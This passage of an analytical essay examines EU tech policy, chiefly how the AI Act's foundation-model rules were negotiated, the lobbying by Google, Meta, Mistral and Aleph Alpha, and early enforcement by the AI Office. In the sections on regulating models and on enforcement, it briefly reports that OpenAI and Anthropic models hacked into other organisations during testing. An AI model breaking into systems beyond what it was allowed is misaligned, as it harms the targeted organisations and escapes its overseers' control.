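An American company with data centres in Frankfurt or Dublin could presumably meet level 1. Level 4 would exclude it, but according to the Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), only about 1 percent of public-sector data would need that level, mostly in defence, national security and critical infrastructure. How much business European providers gain will therefore depend largely on how often authorities ask for levels 2 and 3. The argument Gaia-X's members had about American companies is likely to return at those levels, this time over legal definitions.

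The second Chips Act addresses another subject Cerulus covered in 2021, the plan by Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, for an advanced foundry in Europe that would make chips designed by other companies. In March 2021 the Commission set a target of 20 percent of world chip production by 2030, including the most advanced kinds. Many in the industry doubted the plan, because Europe's chipmakers mostly made older types of chip for cars and machinery, and few European companies would have bought the newest ones. Intel has since cancelled its planned factory in Magdeburg, in 2025, and the EU's current share is less than 10 percent, according to Tech Policy Press. The new act would make it easier for the EU to invest directly in chip projects that span several countries, as Großwald notes.

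### What unnamed insiders can establish

The two investigations proved most reliable on what their sources had seen themselves. People inside Gaia-X knew that decisions were late and knew who was talking to governments, and Scaleway's departure and the interview with Bonfiglio later supported the general picture. Insiders are less reliable about the future. In 2019 a senior telecoms official from northern Europe told Rühlig, also anonymously, that the rest of the continent would follow whatever Germany decided on Huawei. Germany took five more years to decide, and most of the other countries acted without waiting for it.

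Sources' motives also matter, and those of Gaia-X members differed. A French company that wanted the Americans out and an American company that wanted looser rules could both gain by telling a reporter that the project was a mess. Because their aims differed, that description is more believable if both used it, but any one member's account of who was to blame is less believable. At Huawei, current staff risked their jobs by talking, while former staff may have left with a grievance.

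The "more than 20" interviews may also provide less independent evidence than they appear to. People in one company hear the same rumours and speeches, and some of those who spoke to Politico may have been repeating what Ren had told executives in July. The figure also leaves out people who declined to talk, who often have the most to lose or know the most about a decision.

Most importantly, the unnamed sources Politico counted were Huawei's own staff and advisers. They could describe how the company was pulling back, but could only infer why a minister in Stockholm or Rome had turned against it. Rühlig interviewed officials in German ministries, also unnamed, and gave much less weight to Washington's influence.

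## The EU AI Act and the question of who reported what

There is no known AI Act article under Cerulus's byline, either from when the EU was negotiating the law or since it took effect, though one may exist behind Politico's paywall. When he became cybersecurity editor in 2022, Talking Biz News listed the subjects he had covered, and AI was not one of them. He may have edited AI Act stories after that, but he would not have received a byline for editing them.

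Credit for Politico's AI coverage therefore belongs to the reporters named on it. In autumn 2026, for example, Mathieu Pollet and Pieter Haeck reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. Uuk (2026) credits both by name in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

Cerulus was one of nine moderators, along with Haeck, at Politico's AI & Tech Summit in Brussels on 21 April 2022, according to Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts. The speakers included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. Cerulus's session was probably the cybersecurity roundtable he chaired that day, since two of its panelists, David van Weel and Bart Groothuis, are also on the summit's list of speakers. Qwoted doesn't quote him, and no statement of his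 own views on AI has turned up, though podcasts and newsletters are harder to search and may contain one.

### How the talks broke down and recovered

The hardest dispute of the AI Act negotiations was over foundation models, which the final law calls general-purpose AI models. The best-known example was OpenAI's GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Genna (2024) points out in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* that the Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use and did not precisely address such models. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when the negotiations were well under way.

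Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes what happened next. Late in 2022 the member states proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but left the difficult details to the Commission. In March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache suggested treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would catch many harmless activities. In June Parliament settled on separate duties for foundation models. Developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

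By October the negotiators were considering tiers. All foundation models would meet some common requirements, and two groups would face more:

- "very capable foundation models", whose abilities went beyond the state of the art, would need regular outside vetting, independent audits and a strategy for reducing risks;
- "general purpose AI systems at scale", meaning those in very wide use, would have requirements of their own.

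On 10 November a technical meeting on this plan broke down after large EU countries asked to withdraw it, Bertuzzi reported in *EU’s AI Act negotiations hit the brakes over foundation models* for Euractiv, Cerulus's former employer. Euractiv said Italy supported France and Germany, while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentioned only those two. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's representatives left the room because Spain, which was negotiating for the member states, had no clear mandate. The accounts are compatible, since Spain could hardly defend a plan that the largest countries had just rejected. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told IAPP that when he left the room he would have given the law a 0 or 10 percent chance. Five days later he put it at about 50 percent.

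The three governments then wrote a joint paper, which both Reuters and Euractiv obtained. The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to the Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would write model cards, short documents on a model's capabilities and limits, and a new body could check them. There would be no sanctions at first. Euractiv (2023) added that the governments would consider sanctions only after systematic breaches and an impact assessment.

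Reuters expected the paper to speed up the negotiations. Euractiv quoted an anonymous parliament official who called it "a declaration of war", which was a better guide to at least the next week. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on foundation models.

Accounts of that quotation's source also differ. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* credits it to Politico, without naming a reporter, and attributes it to a member of the European Parliament. Euractiv's article says an official made the remark to Euractiv. The same person may have used the phrase with both newsrooms, but only Euractiv's version is first-hand. If GZERO's attribution is wrong, it makes the remark sound weightier than it was by crediting an official's words to an elected politician.

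GZERO also quotes an analyst who thought the three countries could block the law in the Council. Together they had nearly half of the EU's population, which was more than enough, but a blocking minority also needs at least four governments. Time was a more immediate threat. Fortune (2023) noted that the European elections in June 2024 would bring in a new Parliament and a new Commission, and said a delay into the new year was quite likely.

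The final trilogue began on 6 December. According to IAPP, the negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose AI by early the next morning, but the rules on police use of AI then delayed them. Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) records that they agreed on the whole law in the night of 8 to 9 December.

The deal kept two classes of model. All developers have documentation and copyright duties and must give information to the companies that build on their models. Developers whose models carry "systemic risk" must also test them by trying to make them misbehave, and protect them against theft and hacking. Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line* predicted that the systemic-risk class would include only the largest language models. Open-source models get lighter treatment unless they carry systemic risk.

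Some governments were still unhappy and discussed reopening the trilogue, Genna writes. On 2 February 2024 the member states' ambassadors approved the text, ending fears that Germany, France and Italy would block it, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Parliament approved it on 13 March.

The three governments lost on their main demand, self-regulation, because the law imposes binding duties and fines. They did better on scope, because the final text requires only developers of the most powerful models to deal with foreseeable risks, while Parliament had wanted to require this of every foundation model developer.

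### Regulating models or their uses

In the joint paper quoted by Inquirer Technology, France, Germany and Italy argued that the danger comes from how people use AI, not from the technology. The same model can suggest recipes or screen job applicants, and only the second use is likely to harm anyone's rights. On this view, the AI Act's high-risk rules already covered the danger, and further rules for models would add cost without much safety. The governments also had an industrial argument. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to play "in the top AI league". About 150 European companies had warned in an open letter of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks.

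The other side's best argument is that a company using someone else's model may be unable to fix its problems. A bank that builds a loan adviser on another company's model did not choose the training data and cannot retrain the model. It may not even know what to look for, since Stanford researchers found in 2023 that developers rarely disclosed enough about their data and computing power. Genna compares a foundation model to a wholesale component in telecoms, which regulators can supervise separately from the service a customer buys. *Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the claim that no other product is regulated at this level. It points out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, so a model is arguably already a product.

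The two sides disagree about whether a model can be dangerous before anyone has decided what to use it for. The events of summer 2026 count against the three governments on this point. Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Anthropic disclosed that its own had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Anthropic's cases involved none of the uses the law lists as high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring. The separate argument about cost still holds, because a justified rule can be too expensive for a small company. The December deal addressed this by applying the heavier duties only to the largest models.

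### Google's paper against the tiers

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several companies' lobbying papers from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. One of them, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, criticises the October plan in detail. The paper gives no company name or date, but Corporate Europe Observatory attributes it to Google and dates it to mid-October 2023. It reads like the work of an AI developer, because it mentions its authors' own experiments with labelling AI-generated content.

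Google's main technical argument was that the computing power used in training is a poor measure of risk. Better training methods let developers get the same performance from less computation, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. Two models may also use equal computing power when only one has been carefully tested for safety. Google proposed measuring what models can do, much as regulators crash-test cars instead of inspecting how they are made.

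This is a fair criticism of the threshold, but Google acknowledged that suitable benchmarks for the better alternative were not yet established. Legislators therefore used the threshold, a crude measure that they could apply at once, as a presumption. The Commission can exempt a model above it or include one below it.

Comparing Google's requests with the final law gives a mixed result:

| Google's request in October 2023 | The final AI Act |
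|---|---|
| Drop the tier for general-purpose systems "at scale" | Has no such tier |
| Regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications | Imposes duties on all general-purpose models, with some relief for open-source ones |
| Do not use computing power, training data or user numbers as thresholds | Presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and lets the Commission consider data and user numbers |
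| Judge advanced models by benchmarks | Lists benchmarks among the criteria the Commission may consider |
| Do not require outside testers in every case | Requires adversarial testing, which companies may do themselves |
| Write a code of practice with industry | Provides for one |
| Keep the labelling of AI-generated content voluntary | Makes it compulsory |

The paper proves what Google wanted and that the Swedish government received the requests, but it can't prove that anyone changed the law in response. Others wanted some of the same things, and France, Germany and Italy also proposed codes of conduct a month later. The requests that failed show that Google could not simply dictate the text.

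Corporate Europe Observatory also misdescribes an important point in the paper. It reports that Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced foundation models, but in the paper that request applies to the tier for systems "at scale". Google was still asking for light regulation, but it accepted that there might be an extra tier for the most advanced models, provided that it depended on performance and left the details to voluntary codes.

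Corporate Europe Observatory's claim about Microsoft is also a little too strong. In a position paper dated 13 October, four days before the tiered plan became public, Microsoft urged negotiators to focus only on the most capable models. The group takes this as a clear sign of inside knowledge. Inside knowledge is plausible, given how widely trilogue texts circulate, but Google had made a similar request in early September, so a company could have taken this position without seeing a leaked draft.

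Meta went further than either of them by sending governments a 134-page table modelled on the negotiators' working paper. The fourth column, where the agreed text would normally go, contained "Meta's suggestion". An official could have copied its wording into a draft. To show that someone did, a researcher would have to match Meta's wording with later versions of the text.

The group's figures on meetings are good evidence of access. In the part of 2023 that the group examined, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Members of Parliament reported 277 meetings, about two-thirds of them with industry. Parliament nevertheless entered the trilogue with the toughest position of the three institutions.

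### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

The case that lobbying decided the outcome rests mostly on two European start-ups, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), drawing on research by the French group Observatoire des Multinationales and the German group LobbyControl, argues that the two companies "tipped the scales" by working through their own governments.

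Their access was remarkable for companies of their size. Mistral, which had 22 employees, was founded in April 2023, and its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, just over two months later. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" announce it the next. Cédric O, whom the report calls Mistral's main lobbyist, was France's digital minister until 2022 and called for more regulation while in that post. By 2023 he was arguing that the planned rules would effectively prohibit European language models. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat in August.

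LobbyControl also obtained Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers, in which the company argued that the EU should regulate the applications of AI and not the models. The German government later took the same position. This is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, because it connects a specific request with a specific policy. But the idea was already in circulation. The Commission's 2021 proposal had regulated uses, OpenAI had made the same case to the EU before it released ChatGPT, and Microsoft repeated it to the Commission in March 2023. Aleph Alpha may have persuaded German ministers, or given them a national reason to support a position they already held.

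The companies were not always the ones seeking attention. In April 2023 an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry more visible on AI because of the wide media coverage. A government that wants a national champion will invite the most likely candidate to meetings, and to an outsider its calendar will look the same as if the company had pushed for every meeting. Polu's remark is the only direct testimony of influence in this evidence, and it comes from a founder who had reason to be pleased with himself.

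"Tipped the scales" is therefore an inference from access and timing. The documents establish that the two companies had unusual access and that their governments adopted positions that suited them, but not whether France and Germany would have acted differently without those meetings. After the deal, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the law "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis said it was fine. Corporate Europe Observatory reads these remarks as a sign of victory, though companies might say the same about a compromise they could accept.

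In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, which weakened the argument that lighter rules would protect European independence. Bertuzzi asked whether the companies had already been planning the partnership during the negotiations, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The timing justified these questions, but it isn't enough to establish whether either suspicion was correct.

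### Enforcement

The AI Act describes the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms, and the code of practice specifies them in detail. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency and copyright for all of these developers and one on safety and security for those with the most powerful models. A company that does not sign must show its compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, and Meta refused.

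Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* objects that the December 2023 deal moved important protections for fundamental rights and copyright out of the law and into this voluntary code, and that civil society groups then had little real say in writing it. The first objection is only partly right because, although signing is voluntary, the duties the code interprets are in the law and also bind companies that don't sign.

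The EU has meanwhile given the makers of high-risk systems more time to comply. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the AI part on 7 May 2026, according to Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded?* (2026). The final compromise text followed on 13 May. The amendments postpone the high-risk rules by 16 months for some systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for others, to 2 August 2028. Hiring and credit-scoring tools were central to the original proposal, which barely considered foundation models, but they will come under the law later than those models.

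The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) takes its figure of 36 from the size of the unit that evaluates models. Fortune reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. It isn't clear whether the two numbers overlap, but even 74 people would be a small team to supervise the whole industry.

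The office sent its first requests for information that month. Uuk noted that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Civil society groups also urged EU leaders that month to support full enforcement.

In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) saw the law as a shift towards acting before harm occurs, but doubted how enforceable it would be. One difficulty is that the law's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. In the summer's incidents, Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during testing, so the AI Office's authority over such a case could depend on whether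 the model was already on the market.
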